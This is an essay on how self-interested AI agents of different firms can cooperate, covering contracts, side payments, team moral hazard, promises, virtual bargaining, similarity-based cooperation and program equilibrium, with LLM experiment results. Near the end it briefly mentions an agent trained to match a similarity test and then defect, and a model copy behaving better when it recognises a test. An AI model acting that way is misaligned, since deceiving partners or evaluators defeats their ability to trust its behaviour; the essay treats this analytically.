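Meeting one threshold makes the other harder to meet, because better detection usually costs more. Suppose a full inspection always detects defection but costs each firm 2. Inspecting every project would then cost more than the contract is worth. Inspecting one project in four, chosen at random, costs 0.5 on average and leaves a gain of 0.5, but the transfer must now exceed 4. Firms can therefore save money by combining rare inspections with large penalties, but this won't deter a firm that has no money to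 lose.

### Outcomes that need a payment

So far the transfer has been a threat that nobody expects to carry out. Transfers can also form part of the plan. In the variant of the dilemma where the row player gets 5 for defecting alone, a team that maximised the sum would sacrifice the column firm. Now let the row firm agree to pay 2.5 if its agent alone defects:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
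| **D** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still the row agent's dominant action. It gets 2.5 instead of 2 if the column agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column agent defects. The column agent expects this and cooperates, since it then gets 2.5 instead of 1. In this equilibrium each firm gets 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

A contract makes sharing part of the game, which Karpus and Radzvilas required for a team to be able to count on sharing. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the row player can get at most 1 in the base game. If it gives up that 1, the column player can earn 10, and by promising to pay the row player 5 in return, the column player leaves both with 5. Reasoning differently about the base game could not have given the row player 5, because no outcome of that game gives it more than 1.

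This requires payoffs that one party can transfer to another. Money usually qualifies. As a counterexample, Tewolde and colleagues mention an object its owner is emotionally attached to, which would be worth less to anyone who received it.

### Why both sides must accept

A firm might try to skip the negotiation by making a binding promise to pay the other firm for cooperating. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but with 2 subtracted from every payoff. If each player promises to pay 1 when the other cooperates, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

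Cooperation under these promises is very fragile because an agent's action makes no difference to its own firm's payoff, so the agent is equally willing to cooperate or defect. Larger promises would give it a reason to cooperate, but they would not last. If both firms promise 1.1, either one can cut its promise to 1.05, still get cooperation, and save the difference.

In other versions of the dilemma, even this much is impossible. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies two people who can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth 3.

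| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Someone who expects the other to contribute gains 2 by not contributing, so each would have to promise the other 2 for contributing. Suppose the column player makes this promise. Instead of matching it, the row player can promise to pay 1.1 if only the column player contributes, and to pay 3 if the row player itself contributes. The second promise makes contributing worse for the row player than not contributing, whatever the column player does. The column player can see this, so it knows the row player won't contribute. It then gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so it contributes. The row player ends up with 2.9 instead of the 2 it would get by matching the promise.

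Each player can do this whatever the other has promised, because it can also promise to hand back any payment the other's promises would bring it. Each can therefore secure almost 3 against any fixed promise from the other. The two payoffs never add up to more than 4, so no stable pair of promises leads both to contribute. Jackson and Wilkie stress that this happens even without problems of enforcement or information. The players could write promises that lead to the efficient outcome, but "it is simply not in their strategic interests to do so".

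Tewolde and colleagues take this to mean that unilateral promises cannot achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that is too broad for their own table, which has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. There, buying the other agent's cooperation costs just over 1 and leaves the buyer just under 2, which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Buying cooperation is profitable in a symmetric dilemma when an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. These gains are 2 and 1 in Jackson and Wilkie's game, but both are 1 in the firms' game. If a lone defector got 3.1 instead of 3, promises would fail there as well. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, also finds that success depends on the payoffs, and sorts Prisoner's Dilemmas into four classes by whether promised rewards and self-imposed penalties can induce cooperation.

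Promises can even worsen the outcome of a game that had no problem without them. Geffner and colleagues take a version of Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. In one equilibrium, the row driver swerves and gets 1 while the column driver goes straight and gets 2. If the row driver promises to pay 20 in exactly that outcome, swerving is never worthwhile for the row driver, so the column driver has to swerve. The row driver then gets 2 and the column driver gets 0, which lowers the total from 3 to 2.

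The remedy is to let any player void all the promises before they take effect. Geffner and colleagues show that with this veto, every outcome with the highest possible total payoff can be an equilibrium, provided it makes everyone better off than some equilibrium of the base game. The players agree on a set of promises, and if anyone promises something else, they void all the promises and play the base game.

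They doubt that parties will often be able to cancel each other's binding commitments, so they propose letting promises grow in small steps instead. In their example, the only equilibrium gives both players 0, and the best outcome gives the row player 10 and the column player −3. The row player promises to pay the column player 1 in that outcome, then adds 1 each round. After six rounds, the outcome is worth 4 to the row player and 3 to the column player. Either player can end the process after any round. Because promises can grow by at most 1 per round, no single move can destroy the original equilibrium, so a player who departs from the plan ends up with 0. Negotiators reduce arsenals gradually for much the same reason.

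### Refusing to sign

A contract can secure cooperation while leaving bargaining power to determine how the gains are divided. Each party can refuse to sign, but that right guarantees it only what it would get without a contract. If only one firm can propose terms, it might demand a payment of 0.9 in return for mutual cooperation, leaving itself with 2.9 and the other firm with 1.1. The other firm still does better by signing, since it would get only 1 from mutual defection.

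Refusal also brings back the problem of equilibrium selection. Suppose the firms are offered a contract that makes cooperation dominant, and each must accept or refuse without knowing the other's choice. The contract binds them only if both accept, and if either refuses, both agents defect.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Refuse** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Refusing and then defecting is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because accepting is never worse and is sometimes better. This changes if a firm has to spend c on checking the terms before it can accept. Accepting then brings 2 − c if the other firm accepts and 1 − c if it refuses, while refusing always brings 1. A firm should accept only if it thinks the other will accept with probability greater than c, so the firms need assurance about each other before they can have the contract that was supposed to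 make assurance unnecessary.

This difficulty is easy to resolve when there are two parties and one contract. If one firm signs first and the other can see the signature, the second firm gets 2 − c by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs. The first firm can foresee this, so it signs too. The difficulty is harder to resolve when several contracts would work. In the variant with the 5, both firms prefer any payment between 2 and 3 to mutual cooperation, but the row firm wants a payment near 2 and the column firm wants one near 3. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default, such as an equal division of the surplus, for parties that reach no explicit agreement.

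With more than two parties, an agent may gain by not signing the contract. For example, three agents each start with 1 and can contribute it to a common project, where every contribution is worth 0.6 to each of the three. If all contribute, each gets 1.8. If two of them sign a contract to contribute and the third stays out, the two get 1.2 each, still more than the 1 they would have without a contract, and the third gets 2.2. If the third knows that the others will sign anyway, it prefers to stay out, and the total is 4.6 instead of 5.4. The others could pay it to join, but then every agent would want to be the one that holds out for payment.

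Paltseva and Ellingsen reach this conclusion in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, using a general model of contract negotiation. With two players, outcomes are efficient whether or not participation is voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, there are some games where every equilibrium they consider plausible is inefficient, and public goods are the main example. They suggest that joint ownership of the assets people need for their actions can help, because each person then has less to withhold.

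### When the enforcer sees only the result

In all these contracts, the enforcer could tell, at least some of the time, who had defected. But in much joint work, the enforcer sees only what the team produced. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), where "moral hazard" means the temptation to slack off when nobody can observe your effort.

Suppose two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂. Their output is worth e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs an agent e²/2. A little more effort adds 1 to output per unit and costs about e per unit, so each agent should work until e = 1. Output is then worth 2 and each agent's effort costs 1/2, which leaves a surplus of 1.

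If the agents share the output equally, agent 1 receives (e₁ + e₂)/2 and bears an effort cost of e₁²/2. Its marginal benefit from effort is 1/2 and its marginal cost is e₁, so it chooses e₁ = 1/2, and agent 2 does the same. Output is 1, each agent's effort cost is 1/8, and the surplus is 0.75. Each agent exerts half the effort that would maximize the surplus, because half of what it produces goes to the other.

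Unequal shares make things worse. If one agent takes everything, it works at 1, the other does nothing, and the surplus is 0.5. An agent chooses the right effort only if it receives everything it adds, and two agents cannot both have a share of 1. Larger teams lose much more. With ten agents and equal shares, each works at 1/10 and the surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

Holmström proved that no cleverer rule can do better, even one with a sharp penalty for low output, as long as the team's members always divide exactly what they produce. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof, which can be followed with the numbers above. Suppose both agents are supposed to work at 1, but output comes in at 2 − ε, where the shortfall ε is less than 1. Either agent could have caused this by cutting its effort to 1 − ε, which would have saved it ε − ε²/2. The enforcer doesn't know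 which agent to blame, so to deter both, the rule must cut each agent's pay by at least that amount, for a total of at least 2ε − ε². But the team has only ε less to divide, and 2ε − ε² is greater than ε when ε is below 1, so the rule would have to take away more money than the team has lost.

The argument fails if the team can give up money. Suppose a contract pays each agent 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. An agent that slacks saves at most 1/2 and loses 1, so full effort is an equilibrium, and the agents receive everything they produce. But someone outside the team must be ready to take the output whenever it falls short of 2. If output came to 1.9, the agents would much rather divide it than surrender it, and if they expect to be able to do so, the threat of losing it won't deter slacking. The outsider also gains when the team falls short, and might pay one of the agents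 to slack. Even if the contract is enforced, there is a second equilibrium in which neither agent does anything, because reaching 2 alone would cost an agent 2 and earn it 1, so the agents still face a problem of equilibrium selection.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found a way to keep the money inside the team when its members dislike risk. If output is low, Rasmusen's "massacre" contract penalizes every member except one, chosen at random, who collects the penalties. A risk-averse agent dislikes this lottery more than its average result would justify, and that extra aversion provides the missing deterrent. A firm that runs thousands of small projects probably cares about averages, so the scheme would not deter it.

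Internal remedies look better here. A team reasoner whose goal is the total surplus chooses effort 1 under any sharing rule, and the enforcer does not need to observe anything. A prosocial payoff raises effort, but never all the way to 1. With equal shares and a weight of λ on total welfare, each agent chooses an effort of (1/2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 3/4 when λ is 1 and approaches 1 as λ grows.

### When the contract cannot describe what matters

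Holmström's agents know what they should do, but it is hard to prove who did it. Often the right action also depends on circumstances that become known only after the parties sign. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore began developing the theory of *incomplete contracts* for such cases in the 1980s.

The two firms' customer, for example, may turn out to need speed or reliability. Both firms will learn which, but a court could not tell, so no clause can depend on it. Huang and colleagues group together the circumstances that an enforcer cannot tell apart, and a contract must treat every case in a group alike. This is harmless if the same combination of actions is best throughout the group. If the best actions differ, any fixed rule will be wrong in some cases, and on further assumptions they prove that no such contract can avoid a loss of welfare. The firms could leave the matter open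 and decide later, which works well if their interests then agree, as in Hi-Lo, and badly if each prefers a different answer.

They can also *renegotiate*, replacing the contract with a new one once they know more. If the old contract requires speed and the customer needs reliability, both firms can gain by replacing it. But even if the parties always correct the contract in the end, its incompleteness does harm earlier, when they decide how much to invest in the relationship.

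Suppose firm A can spend 3 to adapt its work to a shared codebase, which would add 5 to the value of the project, but no contract can specify the adaptation. After spending the money, A would have to bargain with firm B over the 5. If they split it equally, A would get 2.5 and lose 0.5 overall, so it does not adapt, even though adapting would create a net gain of 2. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

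Grossman, Hart and Moore's answer is *residual control*, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which they identify with ownership. If A owns the codebase, it can use its adaptation without B's consent and keep the full 5. But B may also have an investment to make, say one that costs 2 and adds 3. Whichever firm owns the codebase keeps all the value of its own investment, while the other has to bargain and gets only half the value of its own.

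| | A's investment (cost 3, adds 5) | B's investment (cost 2, adds 3) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A owns the code** | A keeps 5 and invests | B would get 1.5 and doesn't invest | 2 |
| **B owns the code** | A would get 2.5 and doesn't invest | B keeps 3 and invests | 1 |
| **Both invest** | | | 3 |

A should own the code because its investment matters more, though neither arrangement achieves the full gain of 3. In Coase's example, where bargaining was free, who held the rights did not affect the herd. Bargaining is also free here, but ownership matters because the firms invest before they bargain.

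Coase had argued that ownership matters for a different reason. Where contracts are very hard to draw up, a single firm may take over the whole activity and replace bargains with administrative decisions, which have their own costs. Later economists have questioned other parts of the Grossman-Hart-Moore account. Segal and Whinston (2016) drop the assumption that the parties always bargain their way to an efficient result after the fact, and study how property rights affect the bargaining itself. Foss and Foss, in *Coasian and modern property rights economics*, object that Hart's approach makes strong assumptions about how well the law defines and enforces ownership. The objection has some force for code, since owning a codebase gives little control to A if B's agent has already copied it.

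Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more basic objection in 1999. The theory assumes that a contract cannot depend on what a court cannot see. But both firms can see it, and a contract can require them to report what they know and can penalize them for lying. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite the underlying result, which Moore himself had proved with Rafael Repullo. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a suitable game of reports and responses can implement almost any rule for choosing outcomes.

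A clause of this kind could solve firm A's problem when B owns the code. A's work is worth 5 to B if A adapted it and nothing otherwise, and B has to declare whether A did. If B says A did, B pays 4. If B denies it, A can challenge. B must then pay a penalty of 10 and decide whether to buy the adaptation for 3. If B buys it, A receives the 3 and the penalty. If B declines, A also pays 10, and both penalties go to a third party.

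Suppose A did adapt and B lies. If A challenges, B will buy, because it pays 3 for something worth 5, but the penalty leaves it 8 worse off. Telling the truth would have left it 1 better off. If A did not adapt, B would decline to buy and A would lose 10 by challenging, so A does not challenge. B therefore tells the truth, and A invests because it expects to receive 4 for an investment of 3. The court never needs to know whether A adapted. Maskin and Tirole argued further that the parties need not be able to describe future circumstances in advance, provided they can foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities. If they are right, the difficulty of verifying or describing some things does not explain why contracts are incomplete.

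The usual defence of the theory is that parties cannot promise not to renegotiate. Suppose, in the example, that B has lied and A has challenged. If B declines to buy, a useful adaptation goes to waste, so the firms will strike a new deal and split the 5 evenly. B gets 2.5 that way and only 2 by buying for 3, so it declines, and A, who told the truth, pays the penalty. Lowering the price from 3 to 2 fixes this particular clause. Hart and Moore replied to the objection with a model in which such repairs eventually fail. As the number of things the parties might need to trade grows, the best contract they can write becomes worth no more than having none. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found that such clauses can also fail if each party has even slight doubts about what the other has observed.

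This defence seems convincing for people, since courts normally let two parties replace an old agreement with a new one. It is weaker for software agents, because two firms could put their deposits under the control of a program that neither can alter. A report-and-challenge clause might hold in such a program even though it would fail in a paper contract. The firms could still sign a second agreement outside the program to undo its effects, so the program would have to control enough of the money to make that unattractive.

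## Promises, similarity and readable code: devices between the two

Two firms can make an agreement even without a court or tamper-proof program to enforce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely selfish agent will accept the agreement and then defect, because nobody will penalize its firm. Thomas Hobbes concluded in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words, though experiments on people suggest that he was too pessimistic.

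### Agreements that nobody enforces

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups that shared a resource, such as a fishery or a forest, which each member was tempted to overuse. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not punish. Others could fine one another but not talk. A third set talked once and could then fine one another. The members imposed the fines themselves, not an outside authority, and Ostrom and colleagues concluded that self-governance is possible.

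In open discussion, people can explain the problem, come to feel like a group and make promises. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, limited communication to one written message. In their game, player A decides whether to enter a partnership with player B, and B decides whether to do costly work for it, with payoffs in dollars.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 5 | 5 |
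| **A joins, B shirks** | 0 | 14 |
| **A joins, B works** | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 10 |

A's expected payoff is 10 if B works, but A may still get nothing. A payoff of 0 therefore does not prove that B shirked, so no contract can depend on B's choice. A selfish B shirks, and an A who foresees this stays out.

| | B works | A joins | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No message** | 44% | 56% | 20% |
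| **Message from B** | 67% | 74% | 50% |
| **Message from A** | 39% | 67% | 26% |

Messages helped only when they came from B, the player with something to promise. When staying out paid 7 instead of 5, messages from B still raised the share of successful partnerships from 8% to 31%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to work chose to do so, compared with 33% of those who made no such promise. This gap probably overstates the effect of promising, because Bs who already intended to work had less reason not to promise.

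Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting others down. If B thinks A expects B to work with probability τ, shirking leaves A 10τ short of what A expected. If B's sensitivity to guilt is γ, shirking is worth 14 − 10γτ to B and working is worth 10, so B works if γτ is greater than 0.4. A promise raises τ, so it can lead B to work. With γ = 0.6, for example, B would shirk at τ = 0.5 but work at τ = 0.8.

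On this account, a promise matters only because of what it leads the other person to expect. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this with 192 students in Jena. Pairs exchanged messages, and a random draw then picked one of them to make a choice like B's. In half the pairs, Vanberg replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. The chooser knew about the switch and could read the newcomer's earlier conversation, but the newcomer didn't know about the switch. A newcomer who had received a promise from somebody else therefore expected about as much as the original partner.

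Choosers who had made a promise took the generous option 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time with a newcomer who held someone else's promise. Their estimates of what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two cases. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word, apart from any wish to meet expectations. Impressing the experimenter doesn't seem to be the motive either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that rerunning Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under a double-blind procedure gave statistically indistinguishable results.

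An agent that dislikes breaking its word acts as if it would be fined for doing so. Suppose it dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing k units of payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is then the dominant action for an agent that has promised to cooperate when k is greater than 1, the same threshold as for a contractual transfer. A promise needs no enforcer, but it does not influence a purely selfish agent, for which k is zero. Promising is an internal device by both tests. Unlike in team reasoning, the agent needs only a record of what it said, not a view about what is best for the group.

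The weakness is that a selfish agent can make the same promise without giving anything up. The other side therefore has to estimate k, and people have a lifetime of experience estimating it for other people but much less for software.

For language models, the content of the promise seems to matter. In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (ICLR 2026), groups of agents paid into a project that returned nothing until enough had built up. Commitments to a specific number made cooperation substantially higher and steadier, while slogans about working together helped only a little. A number lets the other agents check whether a promise was kept, and in a game with many rounds they can respond if it was not. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a form of enforcement rather than the promise itself. The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, both far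 behind current ones. Tests that compare written agreements with enforced contracts in newer models give better evidence on this point.

### Acting on a bargain nobody struck

Agents that cannot communicate might still work out what they would have agreed to. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people often do this. Each party asks what the two would settle on if they could negotiate openly, then does its part.

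The theory first discards every agreement that one party could exploit by breaking it in a way that benefits itself and hurts the other. It then ranks the remaining, *feasible* agreements by the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement, a measure from John Nash's theory of bargaining. In Hi-Lo this selects Hi-Hi. If one equilibrium gives the players 10 and 1, another gives them 5 each, and failure to agree gives them nothing, the products are 10 and 25. Virtual bargainers therefore choose 5 each, while a team that maximized the sum would choose the first equilibrium.

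In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not a feasible agreement because either agent could defect, taking 3 and leaving the other with 0. The best feasible agreement is mutual defection. Virtual bargaining therefore addresses the selection problem but not the incentive problem, whereas team reasoning claims to solve both.

| Step | Team reasoning | Virtual bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Who is involved** | Members of a group | Parties to an interaction, who may be enemies |
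| **2. What they share** | All identify with the group, and this is common knowledge | Common knowledge of the facts that would decide a negotiation |
| **3. What they want** | The highest value of U, the group's measure | Each wants its own payoff |
| **4. What they select** | The profile with the highest U | The best agreement that neither can exploit |
| **Conclusion** | Do my part | Do my part |

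The third step favors the stronger party when power is unequal. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, imagine a rich gangster and a poor, frightened side-kick who have a stolen watch. A team that maximized total welfare might give it to the side-kick, who needs it more. But both know that the gangster would win any negotiation, so he keeps it without discussion. This is a believable description of how such people behave, but a less appealing design for a small firm's agent, which would concede to a larger firm before being asked for anything.

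Gold and Colman object to the last step. They borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about social contract theories that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. That we *would* have agreed on Hi is not reason enough alone for me to expect you to play it. I also need reason to believe that you are asking what we would agree to and will act on the answer. Virtual bargainers therefore need this assurance about each other, even though they don't need goodwill.

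Misyak and Chater tested the theory on their Boobytrap game, where its predictions differ from those of Nash equilibrium. The game starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 40 and its victim gets 10. It adds a third action, setting a trap, which is the same as cooperating except that the player gets 1 less and anyone who defects against it gets −100. A selfish player never sets the trap, because plain cooperation always gives 1 more. But an agreement that both set it is feasible, because if one player cooperates without a trap to gain the extra 1, the other loses nothing.

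Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played for money, with a new anonymous partner each time. They defected in 92.5% of their choices in the ordinary dilemma, but in only 8.9% when both players could set traps. They set the trap 21.7% of the time, and a rate just above 1 in 14 is enough to make defection unprofitable. Self-interest easily explains the low rate of defection, since against this mix of choices a defector would average about 8 and a cooperator about 28. It is harder to explain why anyone paid for a trap. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that a wish to come out ahead of defectors, or plain error, could also account for it, and eighteen people in a single session are too few to show which explanation is right.

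*How could we make a social robot?* points out that a developer who wanted software to bargain virtually would have to supply a working theory of bargaining. Even the sale of one item is hard to analyse when neither side knows what it is worth to the other. When the payoffs are known, the theory could be useful alongside contracts, for example to determine how much the row firm should pay in the variant of the dilemma where it gets 5 for defecting alone. The product of the two firms' gains is largest at a payment of 2.5, so two virtual bargainers would both propose that amount, which the contract would then enforce.

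### When the other agent decides as you do

In both promises and virtual bargains, each agent treats the other's choice as separate from its own. That assumption is doubtful when both agents run on the same model. In *similarity-based cooperation*, an agent cooperates because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version of the argument in the 1980s. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the same for both players, so two perfectly rational players must make the same choice. They will get either 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, and a player who sees this should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

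The economist John Roemer developed a related idea, the *Kantian equilibrium*, in which no player would gain if everyone made the same change, whereas in a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing its action alone. Mutual cooperation meets Roemer's condition, but mutual defection does not, because both players would do better if both switched. The condition specifies which comparison a player should make. Unlike Hofstadter's argument, it does not require the player to believe that its own choice is evidence about the other's.

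Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is a reason to act. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news, counting everything the choice indicates about the world. If I cooperate, that is evidence that my copy cooperates too. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about. My choice does not cause my copy's choice, so whatever my copy does, I get 1 more by defecting. A causal reasoner therefore defects even against an exact duplicate and gets 1, where two evidential reasoners would each get 2. It can reply that it could not have changed what its duplicate did.

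Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the evidential argument to agents that are similar but not identical. Let b be the chance that the other agent shifts with you if you shift. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that considers cooperating expects 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise, or 2b in all. That beats 1 if b is above 1/2. Starting from mutual cooperation, an agent that considers defecting expects

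b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is no better than 2 if b is at least 1/2. So mutual cooperation is stable from b = 1/2 upward, and above 1/2 it is the only symmetric outcome that is. At b = 0 the condition reduces to Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it selects whatever is best for both when both do the same.

The threshold falls as cooperation becomes more valuable. If the payoff were 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for lone defection, with the others unchanged, b would only have to exceed 1/5. The same reasoning helps in Hi-Lo. An agent at Lo-Lo expects 2b from switching to Hi, so it should switch if b is above 1/2.

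The parameter b is different from p, the chance that the two agents' choices match. If p is the same whichever choice you make, cooperating brings 2p and defecting brings 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds 3/4. A statement that two agents are "70% similar" therefore favours cooperation if it refers to b, but defection if it refers to p.

Similarity also reveals a gap in the test of whether a device works on a purely selfish agent. Such an agent takes the action it expects to bring it the most, but what it expects depends on its theory of rational choice. A selfish evidential agent can cooperate with its copy, while a selfish causal agent will not. Similarity therefore requires no enforcement or concern for others, but it does require both agents to follow a particular theory of rational choice.

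### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told each to maximize its own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that both agents could see this figure, and that each was independently pursuing its own total. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at every level.

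Without a mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost always. With a similarity score, six of the nine went from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero.

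The models' written reasoning partly explains this. At a similarity score of 100%, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection is dominant, that the other agent reasons identically, and that both will therefore defect. They used similarity to predict the other's choice but never considered what would follow if they themselves chose differently. Several of the cooperating models explicitly calculated the threshold of 1/2. Throughout their reasoning, the models pursued their own payoff and rarely showed concern for total welfare, while superrational arguments became more common as the score rose. The score therefore probably didn't work mainly by making models feel like a team.

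Changes to the game mostly had the effects the theory predicts. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. When Gemini used more reasoning, its switch to cooperation became sharper and moved close to a score of 50%. A three-player public goods game was much harder for the models, although its theoretical threshold is also 1/2. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, at scores of 60% and above.

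The prompt's wording affected cooperation more than it should have. When the prompt described the agents as, say, 30% different instead of 70% similar, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

The more serious problem is that the source of the score made little difference to how some models behaved. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score reflected answers to a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or an exam of expert knowledge. They also tried scores based on sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, and told the models that an outside process had produced the sequences. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated about as readily on these random scores as on the others. DeepSeek and Gemma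 largely disregarded the random scores, though not completely when the score reached 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected as usual.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had each pair play. In one version, the score was the rate at which the two models gave the same answers. In the second, each model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself. The table gives average payoffs, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

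| Basis of the score | Rate of identical answers | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Decision-theory puzzles** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Expert exam** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the expert exam, the models' answers differed so much that agreement rates led to almost no cooperation. When the models judged their similarity themselves, however, they rated one another as highly similar and cooperated. In a rough comparison with the earlier CoopEval results, scores based on moral or personality questions did worse than contracts but slightly better than mediators, which are third parties to which agents can delegate their moves.

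Those averages are good, but they don't show that the cooperation was justified. Two models can agree on nearly every moral dilemma while one of them always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as GPT-5.4 mini does. A partner that cooperates because of their agreement gets 0. The case for cooperating depends on b, the chance that the other agent would shift with you *on this decision*, and agreement on other questions is weak evidence of that. A firm could also train its agent to answer the test like other agents and then defect.

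Most of the tested models were cheap. Stronger models may examine a score more critically, but they may also be more open to the underlying argument. In Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, more capable models tended to look more favourably on evidential decision theory.

### Agents that can read each other's code

A causal reasoner ignores similarity because its choice has no effect on the other agent. That changes if the other agent can inspect how it chooses before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program instead of an action. The programs can read each other's text, and then each picks an action. One program that a player could submit is:

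*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between selfish players. The argument needs no evidential reasoning, because submitting a different program causes the other player's program to defect.

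The internal rule "cooperate with those who follow this rule" becomes a commitment once the other side can read it and respond to it, because replacing it then lowers the owner's payoff by 1. If nobody could see the rule, it would be only a disposition, and its owner would do better to replace it with defection. The agent still plays the original game, and no third party takes money from anyone.

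Tennenholtz's program is fragile, however. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two texts different, so if two developers independently wrote the same rule, their programs would probably defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a sturdier rule. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because one of the simulations eventually cooperates outright and each earlier one copies it. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 if ε is below one half.

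Even when programs can read each other's code, their owners still need some way to settle on one equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither owner gains by changing its program alone. Many other divisions of the gains can be equilibria too.

A similarity score can protect a cooperating agent against defection, as readable code can, if someone calculates it from the rules the agents are about to use. Kundu and colleagues contrast their set-up with earlier work by Oesterheld and others, in which players submit policies and each policy receives a measure of how much the two differ. A player that submits "always defect" against a policy of "cooperate if the difference is small" raises the measured difference and loses the other's cooperation. A score from last month's personality test doesn't give this protection, because defecting today does not change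 it.

The difficulty for each firm is verifying that the other's agent will still be running the disclosed code when it makes its decision, and that the agent's owner cannot override it. The inspection must also cover everything that affects the choice, because one hidden instruction to defect would make the rest of the disclosure useless. For an agent built on a language model, this includes the model's numerical weights, its standing instructions and any tools or stored notes it uses.

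Even full disclosure may not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict what a large model will do by reading its weights. The other side could run a copy of the model, as Oesterheld's program does, but the copy might recognise the test and behave better than the original. Firms may also refuse to hand over weights or confidential instructions. A platform operator could hold both agents in a sealed environment and run the checks itself, but both sides would then have to trust an outside party, as they do with a contract.

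An operator with that much control could often record the agents' actions and enforce an ordinary contract instead, which would be simpler. Inspecting the agents beforehand works better when the action leaves little trace, as with careless work, because it might still find an instruction to save effort wherever nobody will notice.

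## What "we"-framing does to people and to language models

Inspecting an agent may reveal its instructions, but an experimenter usually sees only its choices, and different kinds of reasoning can lead to the same choice. If an agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma after someone tells it that it and its partner are a team, the cause may be team reasoning, altruism or similarity, or the agent may have taken the word "team" as a hint about what the person wanted.

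### Telling the explanations apart

A different game can distinguish between some of these explanations. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used games in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. In one of them, the players get 10 each if they match on any of three options, which they cannot tell apart, and 9 each if they match on a fourth.

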